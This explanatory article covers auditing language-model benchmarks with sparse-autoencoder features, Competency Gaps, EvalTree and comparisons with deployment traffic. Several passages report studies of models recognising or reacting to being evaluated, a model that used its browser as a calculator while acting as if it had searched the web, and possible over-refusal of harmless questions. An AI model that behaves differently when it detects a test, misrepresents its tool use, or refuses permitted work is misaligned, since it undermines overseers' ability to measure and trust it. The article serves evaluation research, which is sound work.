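For a third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports that the same pruning raised the AUC by 0.077, but concludes that the task needs all eight features. That conclusion would make sense only if pruning had lowered the AUC, so the direction of the change may be a misprint.

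#### Whether the auditor needs an SAE

Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an SAE feature predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The feature was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation, so a detector trained on that dataset might have learned its punctuation patterns and little about AI writing.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used the labels of the most predictive features, and the texts that activated them, to look for spurious correlations and mislabeled examples in their datasets. The SAE looked promising at first, and the faults it found were real, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results for both problems.

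An auditor should start with simple checks, such as comparing the length and punctuation of correct and wrong options, or training a logistic regression on ordinary activations or dense embeddings to tell them apart. If the regression succeeds, reading the options it is most confident about may reveal the cue. Another check is to give a model the options without the question and see whether it beats chance, though it can also do this through knowledge, since some wrong options are absurd whatever the question. SAE features are most useful when one of these checks finds a problem but the auditor can't identify the cue behind it.

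### Features that appear together unexpectedly

Cues can also involve two properties of the text and no answer label. If all the French questions in a test are about cooking, a poor score on them could reflect weak French or weak knowledge of cooking. Jiang and colleagues search for such pairs with normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. Let $P(j)$ be the share of texts in which feature $j$ is active, and $P(j,k)$ the share in which both $j$ and $k$ are active. Then

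$$\mathrm{NPMI}(j,k) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(j,k)}{P(j)\,P(k)}}{-\ln P(j,k)}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times more often the two features appear together than they would by chance. Dividing by $-\ln P(j,k)$ puts the result on a scale where 1 means the features always appear together and 0 means they are independent.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. If no other text has emojis, the NPMI is 1. If 90 other texts also have them, the two features appear together ten times as often as expected by chance, and the NPMI is $\ln 10 / \ln 100 = 0.5$. Every Croatian text still has emojis, so someone testing a model's Croatian would want to know about the second case too. Conditional occurrence, the larger of $P(j \mid k)$ and $P(k \mid j)$, is 1 in both cases, so it catches the second. Jiang and colleagues preferred NPMI because many more pairs have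 high conditional occurrence, which made it hard to choose a cut-off.

Searching for high NPMI alone mostly finds obvious pairs, such as dogs and pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. In their searches of real text, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. They also drop pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these are often one concept with two labels.

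Another of their filters removes features with labels about syntax, which they consider less interesting. An auditor of a benchmark should probably keep those features, because punctuation and layout are common sources of spurious cues. The auditor also needs to set a minimum number of texts in which a feature must be active, because two features that are active only in the same single text have an NPMI of 1, the maximum.

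#### A test with planted correlations

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues added 10 texts written by a language model to 990 texts from the Pile. The added texts were in Croatian with many emojis, discussed baseball rules in slang, or gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The last group contained two planted links, between economics and academic tone and between economics and conservatism. The SAE search recovered all the planted links. A language model that read the texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

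They repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which the language model read in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model reported each planted link.

| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
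| Economics and conservatism | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The language model found every link at least once when the planted texts made up 0.5% or more of the collection, so someone who read all ten lists would have seen all the links. At 0.2%, it missed three of the four links.

The comparison gave the SAE two advantages. The language model could report only ten correlations per batch, but the SAE search had no such limit. The researchers also knew what they had planted and counted an SAE pair as a success if its labels contained certain keywords. For the Croatian texts, a feature for Russian or Slavic text paired with one for emoticons was enough. An auditor who didn't know about the planted texts would have to notice that pair in a long list and work out what it meant. Still, the SAE search is repeatable and misses less, which matters when a cue affects only a few items.

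#### Comments and web text

Jiang and colleagues then searched 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments collection and 5,000 texts from the Pile. To check the pairs, they wrote a new label for each feature, had a language model judge which texts fitted each label, and recalculated the NPMI from those judgements. The SAE pairs generally had higher verified NPMI than pairs proposed by a language model, random feature pairs, or pairs from a topic model based on word counts. But they had prompted the language model to propose correlations "even if small", which partly explains why its pairs were weaker.

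In CivilComments, features for offensive language appeared together with features for race, gender and religion. If a test of toxicity detectors uses such comments, and the offensive ones mention religion more often than the harmless ones, a detector can gain accuracy by flagging any mention of religion. The auditor would have to compare the two groups directly to check for this difference.

In the Pile, question-and-answer features appeared with software features, and biographical features appeared with features for category lists. The first pair came from discussions in the style of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second came from Wikipedia articles that end in a list of categories. Both sites are major sources for the Pile, so the search had in effect identified where the texts came from. The language model also linked programming to the question-and-answer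 format, with a verified NPMI of about 0.84, so finding that link didn't require an SAE.

In a benchmark, a feature that correlates with the source of the questions can matter as much as one that correlates with the answers. If all the software questions come from one website, a model that has seen the site during training may recognise its format, and its score on those questions may be a weaker measure of how well it handles software in general.

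#### A phrase that Tulu 3 learned

The same search works across paired texts, such as a prompt and its response. Jiang and colleagues ran it on 10,000 examples sampled from the data that developers used to turn Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model called Tulu 3. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompts appeared with features for hope in the responses, because responses to mathematics prompts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The developers had asked for this wording when they used a language model to write those examples. The baseline language model did not find the link.

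To find out whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit and from which cues, the researchers compared the prompts whose responses had the phrase with other prompts. They found five candidate properties and wrote new prompts that varied each one. Tulu 3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character in it, and sometimes for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used it.

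The phrase is harmless, but the experiment is a good model for auditing a test. An auditor can use questions and reference answers in place of prompts and responses, search for unexpected pairs, and then write new items that vary only the suspected cue. Without their new prompts, the researchers would have known that the phrase was associated with mathematics in the data, but not that a character and a list of parts could trigger it in a coding problem.

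### A model's score on each feature

Competency Gaps, the method that Bohacek and colleagues use to measure coverage, also breaks a model's score down by feature. As before, $m_i$ is the model's score on item $i$ and $\bar a_{i,j}$ the average activation of feature $j$ over its tokens. The model's score for feature $j$ on benchmark $b$ is a weighted average in which items that activate the feature more count for more:

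$$M_{b,j} = \frac{\sum_{i\in b} m_i\,\bar a_{i,j}}{\sum_{i\in b}\bar a_{i,j}}$$

Suppose a feature is active on two items, with average activations of 0.4 and 0.1, and the model gets the first wrong and the second right. The model's score for the feature is (0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2, while its ordinary accuracy is 0.5.

The formula can be rearranged to separate the benchmark's overall score, $S_b$, from the part that depends on the feature:

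$$M_{b,j} = S_b + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(m,\bar a_j)}{\mathrm{mean}(\bar a_j)}$$

The covariance is negative if the feature tends to be stronger on items the model gets wrong. In the example, it is −0.075 and the mean activation is 0.25, so the feature's score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A feature with no relation to success gets the benchmark's overall score.

To combine benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average $M_{b,j}$ over every benchmark in which the feature is active, so a feature's result depends on which benchmarks it appears in. If a model scores 40% on one benchmark and 90% on another, a feature unrelated to success gets 0.4 when it appears only in the first and 0.9 when it appears only in the second. Subtracting $S_b$ before averaging would remove this difference.

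#### High and low features for Llama 3.1 8B

These are some of the features on which Llama 3.1 8B scored highest and lowest over the ten-benchmark suite:

| Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|
| "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming" | "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" |
| "The assistant is about to provide an illustrative example" | "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions" |
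| "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best" | "Code examples and explanations of palindrome checking algorithms" |
| "Legal reasoning and argumentation patterns in multiple choice questions" | "Mathematical addition operator in calculations" |

Other low-scoring features concerned historical dates, professional boundaries, differentiation notation and intuitive understanding. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the model does well on coding and on helpful or flattering behaviour, and poorly on refusing requests and setting boundaries. Because these results match known weaknesses, including sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), the researchers see them as support for the method.

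But none of the ten benchmarks asks a model to write a program, so the high score for iteration in programming can't show that Llama programs well. It shows that Llama tended to answer correctly when a question activated that feature, whatever the question was about. The low score for polite rejection means only that Llama often gave wrong answers to questions that activated that feature. Llama may have gotten them wrong by refusing harmless questions about stereotypes in the bias tests, which would be the opposite of trying too hard to please. Reading those questions and Llama's responses would show whether it did.

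#### Which scores count as gaps

Bohacek and colleagues define a model gap as a feature whose overall score is below a small cut-off, which they give as $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. A model would have to fail almost every item that activates the feature to score that low. The example score of 0.2 is poor, but it is about 30 times the cut-off.

However, the paper counts more than 8,000 gaps for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma 2 2B, about 18% and 62% of the features for which Gemini judged relevance. It gives no other cut-off for model gaps. The counts may be this large because they use a higher cut-off that the paper doesn't mention, or because many of the features are active on only a few items, all of which the model got wrong. A single wrong answer is enough for a score of zero. For three of the other models, the published examples exclude such cases by including only features with at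 least 50 items in at least five benchmarks, but the paper doesn't apply this rule to the counts. Until someone checks the code, the counts are not a reliable measure of how many weaknesses either model has.

The problem also affects the paper's comparisons with other tools. AutoDetect uses language models to write test questions and grade the answers. Across 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction following, it found weaknesses in 43 for Llama. Competency Gaps found 42 of those 43, which Bohacek and colleagues report as 98% agreement, but it also flagged all 73 of the other categories. For Gemma, Competency Gaps flagged all 116.

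A second comparison used 11 categories from garak, a tool that probes models for safety and security weaknesses. Competency Gaps flagged nine of the 11 for Llama and all 11 for Gemma. A method that flags nearly everything will match almost any list of weaknesses, so these comparisons are very weak evidence that the gaps are real.

Many features match each category, which may explain why so many categories were flagged. If 18% of features are gaps and five unrelated features match a category, the chance that at least one of them is a gap is 63%. If 62% of features are gaps, that chance is over 99%. A fairer comparison would rank the categories by average score and check whether AutoDetect's 43 are near the bottom.

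### When a feature is active on the hardest items

A model may score low on questions with a given feature because those questions are hard, whether or not the feature itself causes trouble. Differentiation notation, for example, appears in calculus questions, which are harder than grade-school arithmetic for most models. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound and leave correcting for item difficulty to future work.

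In this invented test, a model correctly answers 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard items, whether or not a feature is active.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 10 items, 9 right | 90 items, 81 right |
| Hard items | 40 items, 12 right | 60 items, 18 right |
| All items | 50 items, 42% right | 150 items, 66% right |

The feature seems to lower the model's score by 24 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because the feature is more common in hard items. Comparing items of the same difficulty, which is called matching, shows that the feature has no effect.

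If difficulty is a number instead of two groups, the auditor can use a regression. With $d_i$ as the difficulty of item $i$ and $p_i$ as the probability that the model answers it correctly,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha - \gamma\,d_i + \beta_j\,\bar a_{i,j}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the general level of success, and $\gamma$ sets how much difficulty matters. If $\beta_j$ is clearly below zero, the model does worse on items with feature $j$ than their difficulty predicts. When items come from several benchmarks, each benchmark should have its own $\alpha$.

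The auditor can't estimate item difficulty from the tested model's own answers, because the regression is meant to explain those answers. The failure rates of other models are a good alternative, but they hide weaknesses that all the models share. If every model struggles with palindromes, the palindrome items will get high difficulty values, and the regression won't show that the tested model is weak on them. The result then describes how the tested model compares with the others, which is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding what a model can do.

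Ratings by people, such as MATH's difficulty levels, avoid this problem. But a question that is easy for a person may be hard for a model, for example because of how the model splits words into tokens. An auditor can run the regression with both kinds of difficulty and check whether a feature stands out in each. With tens of thousands of features, some will stand out by chance, so the auditor should confirm the findings on items left out of the regression.

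#### Changing the names in a logic problem

A more direct approach is to change only the suspected feature of an item, so that difficulty can't differ for any other reason. Bohacek and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B, which had a low score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names". They wrote a logic problem about two people in the style of LogicBench and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right in 80% of runs without names and 30% with them. Bohacek and colleagues call this direct evidence of a real weakness.

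The difference is large, but there were only 20 runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the names made no difference. For 8 of 10 against 3 of 10, the two-sided probability is about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With the same percentages and 20 runs in each group, it would be about 0.004.

More runs of the same prompt would not show that foreign names are the cause. Naming the people at all may have made the problem harder, and a version with names such as John and Peter would test that. The two names might also be easy to confuse with each other. And the result comes from a single logic problem, so it may depend on how that problem is worded.

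A better experiment would use perhaps 50 logic problems, each written once with no names, once with common English names and once with names from each of several other languages. Comparing versions of the same problem would control for differences in difficulty between problems. If the model did worse with Arabic names than with English ones on most problems, this would be good evidence that the names affect its performance.

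### Grouping items by ability with EvalTree

EvalTree (Zeng et al., 2025) groups items by the abilities they require instead of by features in their text. A language model briefly describes the ability each item requires. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering program groups these repeatedly, so that broad abilities branch into narrower ones. EvalTree then calculates the tested model's accuracy on each branch, with a confidence interval. It reports a branch as a weakness if the upper end of the interval is below a threshold the auditor chooses.

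The interval reduces false positives from small samples. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at 42.7%, Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on MATH in Bohacek and colleagues' EvalTree run. If the model gets 6 of 30 items right on a branch, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 36%, so the branch counts as a weakness. If it gets 2 of 10 right, its accuracy is still 20%, but the upper limit is about 51%, so the branch doesn't count. Competency Gaps doesn't have this safeguard for individual features.

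Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH for all five of their models:

| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Weaknesses over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3% | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.7% | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9% | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.1% | 57 |

The two weakest models had the fewest weaknesses, probably because a model that fails almost everywhere has one broad weakness and few separate ones. The number of weaknesses therefore doesn't measure how good a model is.

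Item difficulty can still confound EvalTree's results. At the strictest threshold, the first weakness it listed for both Llama and Qwen3-4B was a branch on advanced techniques for functions, sequences and series. These items may be hard for most models of this size. Matching or regression on difficulty would work for branches as it does for features, and would show whether either model does worse on this branch than expected for items this hard.

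EvalTree's descriptions are easier to act on than the feature labels in Competency Gaps. For the DeepSeek model, EvalTree listed polynomial roots, operations on vectors and matrices, and systems of linear equations. Competency Gaps listed boxed numerical answers, multi-digit numbers and blocks of C# code. A developer could write new training problems from EvalTree's list, but would have to read many items to learn what the Competency Gaps labels mean. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that the model handles the form of mathematical reasoning well and its substance badly, but that is only one possible reading of the labels.

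EvalTree builds its tree from a single benchmark, so the branches for MATH don't carry over to GSM8K, whereas SAE features can be used to compare any number of benchmarks. EvalTree's descriptions of ability are also unlikely to mention names, layout or other properties that shouldn't affect the answer. A tree of abilities is therefore the better starting point for finding out which skills a model lacks. Features are more useful for finding other possible problems, provided the auditor tests each one with new items.

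## Comparing a test set with deployment traffic

An auditor compares a benchmark with deployment traffic to judge whether a high score is likely to carry over to real use. The auditor can compare how often each feature appears in the two collections, calculate the share of traffic that falls in clusters with no test item, and train a classifier to tell the collections apart.

### Preparing the two collections

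The auditor must first decide what counts as one piece of traffic. Sampling by message gives a coding session with fifty user messages fifty times the weight of a single question, while sampling by conversation gives them equal weight. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) samples individual user messages and keeps the conversation up to each one. This suits a study of how often a model's responses will go wrong. For a benchmark of single questions, the opening messages of conversations are a closer match.

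Sampled traffic also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it. They suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best to sample.

The next step is to remove private data. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations after a program had removed identifying information. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Even a sample drawn by the developer can therefore lack much of the developer's business traffic. If the removal program replaces names with placeholders, the auditor should also run it on the test items, or the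 placeholders will look like a difference between the collections.

Longer texts tend to activate more features, so the two collections need to be matched on length. The auditor can sort both into length bands and draw the same number of texts from each collection in every band. To match format, the auditor should remove answer options, standard instructions and system prompts (text that a developer puts before the user's message to steer the model). Otherwise these would produce the largest differences and push differences in subject far down the list. The comparison is also worth running on the original texts, because a difference in format can itself matter. If users never ask multiple-choice questions, a multiple-choice score may not predict how well the model answers the questions they do ask.

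Both collections also need the same reader model, layer and rule for combining tokens. Even then, an SAE trained on chatbot conversations, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, may represent the traffic in more detail than the test set.

### Differences in feature frequency

Dataset diffing subtracts how often a feature appears in one collection from how often it appears in the other. If $f_j$ is the share of texts in which feature $j$ is active, then

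$$\Delta_j = f_j^{\text{traffic}} - f_j^{\text{test}}$$

In this invented example, the auditor compares 1,000 test items with 1,000 prompts.

| Feature | Test items | Traffic prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages and proportions | 300 | 20 | −28 points |
| Requests to improve a draft | 0 | 110 | +11 points |
| Pasted text with no question | 0 | 60 | +6 points |
| Questions about medicine doses | 0 | 20 | +2 points |

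Jiang and colleagues keep the 200 features with the largest differences, dropping any with a difference of 3 points or less. A language model relabels these features and merges them into at most ten statements about how the collections differ. Another model then checks each statement against every text.

With the 3-point minimum, the auditor would never see the feature for medicine doses. A ratio of frequencies works better for rare features. To avoid dividing by zero, the auditor can estimate each frequency as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, where $K$ of $N$ texts have the feature. Williams and colleagues use this adjustment for rare misbehaviours. With this adjusted ratio, medicine doses are 41 times as common in the traffic as in the test. But a feature that appears in one prompt and no test items gets a ratio of 3, so the auditor should also set a minimum count.

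#### Tests with known differences

To check the method, Jiang and colleagues ran it on collections whose differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from each genre with 500 descriptions from other genres. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones and compared each rewritten set with the originals. GPT-5 then scored how well the labels of the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

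The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the casual tone, the top feature was for slang and informal speech, which is an exact match. For the organised tone, it was for transitions between questions and answers in educational text, which is related but not an exact match. For the imaginative tone, the top feature was for groups gathering to share stories, and it scored 0.

As a baseline, GPT-5 read the two collections and described the main difference in a sentence. It scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, which was better than the SAE for genres and about the same for tones. The scoring may also have favoured the SAE. When scoring, GPT-5 had instructions to use the closest match if a description listed several items, which probably gave the SAE five chances and the baseline one. These were also easy cases, because the known difference affected every text in a collection.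 A kind of request that makes up 2% of traffic would be much harder to find.

A stronger argument for diffing is that it used about 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than the methods based on language models in the comparisons of model responses, though an auditor with only two collections should expect a reduction near the low end. An auditor would also have to adapt the language-model methods, because they compared responses to the same prompt and a test item has no matching item in the traffic.

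#### Telling a model that it is being evaluated

Jiang and colleagues also used diffing to study how a model responds when told that it is being tested. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems from the APPS benchmark with the system prompt "You are being evaluated", with "You are being deployed in production", and with no system prompt. They compared the model's responses to the same problems, so their results don't show how APPS differs from what programmers ask in real use.

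With the evaluation prompt, responses stated the problem's objective 23.4 percentage points more often than with no system prompt, and gave a structured, step-by-step analysis 22.3 points more often. With the deployment prompt, they broke the problem into steps 18.2 points more often and announced a plan 17.1 points more often. Because both prompts made the responses more structured, some of the effect may come from having any system prompt. A third prompt that mentioned neither evaluation nor deployment would test this.

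### Traffic in clusters with no test item

An auditor can group the traffic by what people want and check which groups the benchmark misses. The steps are to embed the prompts, cluster them with K-means and assign each test item to the nearest cluster. If $n_k$ of the $N$ prompts are in cluster $k$, the uncovered share is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \,:\, \text{no test item in } k} n_k$$

Here is an invented case with 10,000 prompts and 200 test items:

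| Cluster | Prompts | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 3,000 | 40 |
| Writing and editing | 2,500 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 2,000 | 110 |
| Personal advice | 1,500 | 0 |
| Mathematics homework | 1,000 | 50 |

The uncovered share is (2,500 + 1,500)/10,000, or 40%.

The uncovered share depends heavily on the number of clusters. With a single cluster, it would be zero. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, a 200-item test could reach at most 200 of them, so at least 80% of the traffic would be uncovered. Even 200 prompts drawn at random from the traffic would leave about 82% uncovered. An auditor should therefore calculate this baseline, using as many random prompts as the test has items, and report how far the test's uncovered share exceeds it.

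K-means also assigns every item to a cluster, even if none fits well. A competition geometry problem would probably go into the homework cluster, although few pupils ask for help with anything like it. One remedy is to count an item only if it is about as close to the cluster's centre as the prompts are.

#### Developers' own usage reports

AI companies already group their traffic this way. In Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use its Claude models, a language model describes each conversation and a program clusters the descriptions, so analysts can study the clusters without reading individual chats. Anthropic publishes results in its Economic Index series. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common tasks, most of them related to coding, made up 24% of the sampled conversations.

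The other 76% is spread over about 3,000 tasks, an average of 0.025% each. If those tasks were equally common, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss about 78% of them. It would miss more in practice because some tasks are rarer than others. A test set that matches the traffic's proportions can therefore leave out most of the tasks people use the model for.

The mix of uses also changes within months. The next edition covered one million conversations from February 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that usage was more spread out than in the previous edition. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. The report also separates use of Anthropic's own apps from use of the API, which matters to an auditor because a benchmark could match what people ask in the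 chat app but differ greatly from what businesses send through the API.

These reports describe usage but don't compare it with a benchmark. To do so, an auditor would have to sort the test items into the same list of tasks. Bohacek and colleagues say researchers still lack a detailed view of how benchmark content relates to real use, and cite *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), by Miller and Tang, among the work on that question.

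### Training a classifier to tell the collections apart

A classifier can show how different the two collections are overall. The auditor trains it on half of the test items and half of the prompts, then measures its accuracy on the other halves. If it gets a share $a$ of them right, with equal numbers from each collection, then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}} \ge 2a - 1$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far apart the two sources are, as it does in *Less is Enough*. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

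Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 450 of 500 test items and 470 of 500 deployment prompts. Its accuracy is 92%, so the difference is at least 0.84. The auditor then removes the answer options, matches the lengths and trains a new classifier, which identifies 350 items and 370 prompts. Accuracy falls to 72% and the bound to 0.44, so the first classifier relied heavily on format. The auditor can read the texts the second classifier is most confident about to find out what it uses. An accuracy near 50% would show only that this classifier failed to separate the two sets, since a better one might succeed.

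The classifier's output can also give a rough estimate of the score a model would get on traffic. If the classifier gives item $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being traffic, the auditor weights the item by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Suppose a test has four items with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and a model fails the first and passes the rest. The weights are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The plain score is 75%, and the weighted score is 1.5/5.5, or 27%. The first item has 73% of the total weight, which is a sign that the test contains little that resembles real use. Weighting also cannot correct for uses that the test leaves out completely.

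#### Language models as classifiers

Researchers have studied this question mainly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. They usually ask a language model to classify each transcript instead of training a classifier. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce responses for several sets of tests, including SWE-Bench and the mathematics competition AIME. They then used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as coming from a test or from ordinary use. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, and 5.38% of the production conversations. By the bound above, the two kinds of transcript differ by at least 0.93.

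The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It mostly misjudged production conversations in which people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. A benchmark could therefore be reworded to look much less like a test and still cover the wrong subjects.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found less separation. They asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five of the best-performing questions from a pool of 20, such as whether the requester seems to know already what a good response looks like. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The separation may be lower because their real-use transcripts are public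 and lean towards coding sessions.

Li and colleagues also found a serious confound. When six models each judged real sessions produced by all six, every judge rated the sessions from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The model that had produced a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, and regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove the effect. If the test transcripts come from one model and the traffic from another, a classifier may partly learn to recognise the model. Li and colleagues recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same model family as the judge. An auditor who cares only about test items can avoid the problem by comparing only the users' messages.

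*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task that make a model suspect a test from cues in the environment around it. If an odd request makes the model suspicious, the test is still representative as long as users make the same requests, because the model would be equally suspicious in real use. Suspicion caused by the environment, such as a file system that looks artificial, is a fault in the test. As examples of real use, the institute used sessions in which its own staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

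### Public conversations as a substitute for traffic

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs, so they use public data, such as that from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better response. Bohacek and colleagues ran Competency Gaps on this data with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader model, counting a win for Llama as 1 and a loss as 0. They used features from the prompts and the responses.

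The best-covered features included step-by-step mathematical explanations and numbered steps in instructions. Llama scored best on features for multiple-choice formats and for legal reasoning in multiple-choice questions, and worst on features for breaking down complex topics and for password security.

This is weak evidence of what the visitors wanted, because the features came partly from the chatbots' responses, and chatbots often answer in numbered steps even when nobody asks them to. The mathematical feature was also among the best covered in the suite of ten benchmarks, perhaps because it has high values whenever it activates. Another problem is that the win rates must belong to a Llama model earlier than Llama 3.1, since Bohacek and colleagues used arena data from 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024.

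People who visit an arena know they are comparing chatbots, so they probably ask more puzzles and trick questions than people at work do. They also have no reason to upload a contract or connect their email. Arena data is a reasonable source for how people word casual questions but a poor guide to how common each kind of use is.

Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat, another public collection, represents real traffic. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their anonymised chats published. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations, regenerated the last response in each with three newer models, and used the results to predict how often each model would misbehave in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions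 from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

An outsider can therefore get rough rates from old public chats, at least for ChatGPT, the product that WildChat came from. The result doesn't show that WildChat has the same mix of subjects as current traffic, which a benchmark auditor needs to know. There is even less public data for coding agents. Li and colleagues relied mostly on sessions published by the programmers themselves, who may not be typical users.

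### Tests built from production data

A developer with its own logs can build the test directly from traffic. Williams and colleagues do this with deployment simulation, which takes a real conversation up to a user's message, has an unreleased model write the next response, and grades that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three GPT-5-series models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

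For misbehaviours whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an existing OpenAI test made of production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These figures cover only the categories for which both methods gave a prediction. This is good evidence that ordinary prompts predict behaviour in ordinary use better than deliberately difficult ones do. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

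Realistic prompts were also not enough to make the simulation accurate. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For tests in which a model uses tools, an auditor who compares only the prompts may miss more important differences in the environment.

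#### Long sessions with tools

A typical coding agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs and sending network requests. To recreate such sessions safely, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate each tool's response. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. They then showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. The rate rose to 49.5% after the simulator gained access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

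These sessions are far too long for the interface Jiang and colleagues used, which accepts 2,048 tokens. An auditor can instead use features or embeddings to compare the opening requests with the benchmark's task descriptions, and compare the rest by simple counts, such as session length and how often the agent uses each tool. These counts would show, for example, that a benchmark's tasks end after ten tool calls when real ones need a hundred. They would not show whether users change what they want halfway through a session. Detecting that would require a separate comparison of the later user messages.

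#### Rating and improving realism

For tests that people or models have written from scratch, researchers can ask people how realistic the items seem. In *Pressure Reveals Character (2026)*, participants rated 100 scenarios from an alignment test on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall realism score of 4.10 averages five ratings, including whether the scenario tests the intended behaviour and whether the subject is important. The plausibility rating, meaning how likely the scenario is in real use, is the closest to what a traffic comparison measures. It was 3.86, while the other four averaged 4.16. The lower figure partly reflects deliberate attacks on the model, which are rare in ordinary use.

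*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds (2026)* describes two ways to make simulated tests more realistic. In the first, a model that plays the user and the environment writes several possible next steps, revises them with feedback from a copy of the tested model, and continues with the most realistic one. The second puts the tested model inside the kind of software that real coding agents use. Combining the two methods improved realism more than either did alone. They make a given scenario more realistic, but they do not show how often such scenarios occur in deployment.

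### When a test should not match the traffic

A test set that mirrors deployment traffic will contain few of the rare requests that can do the most harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate.

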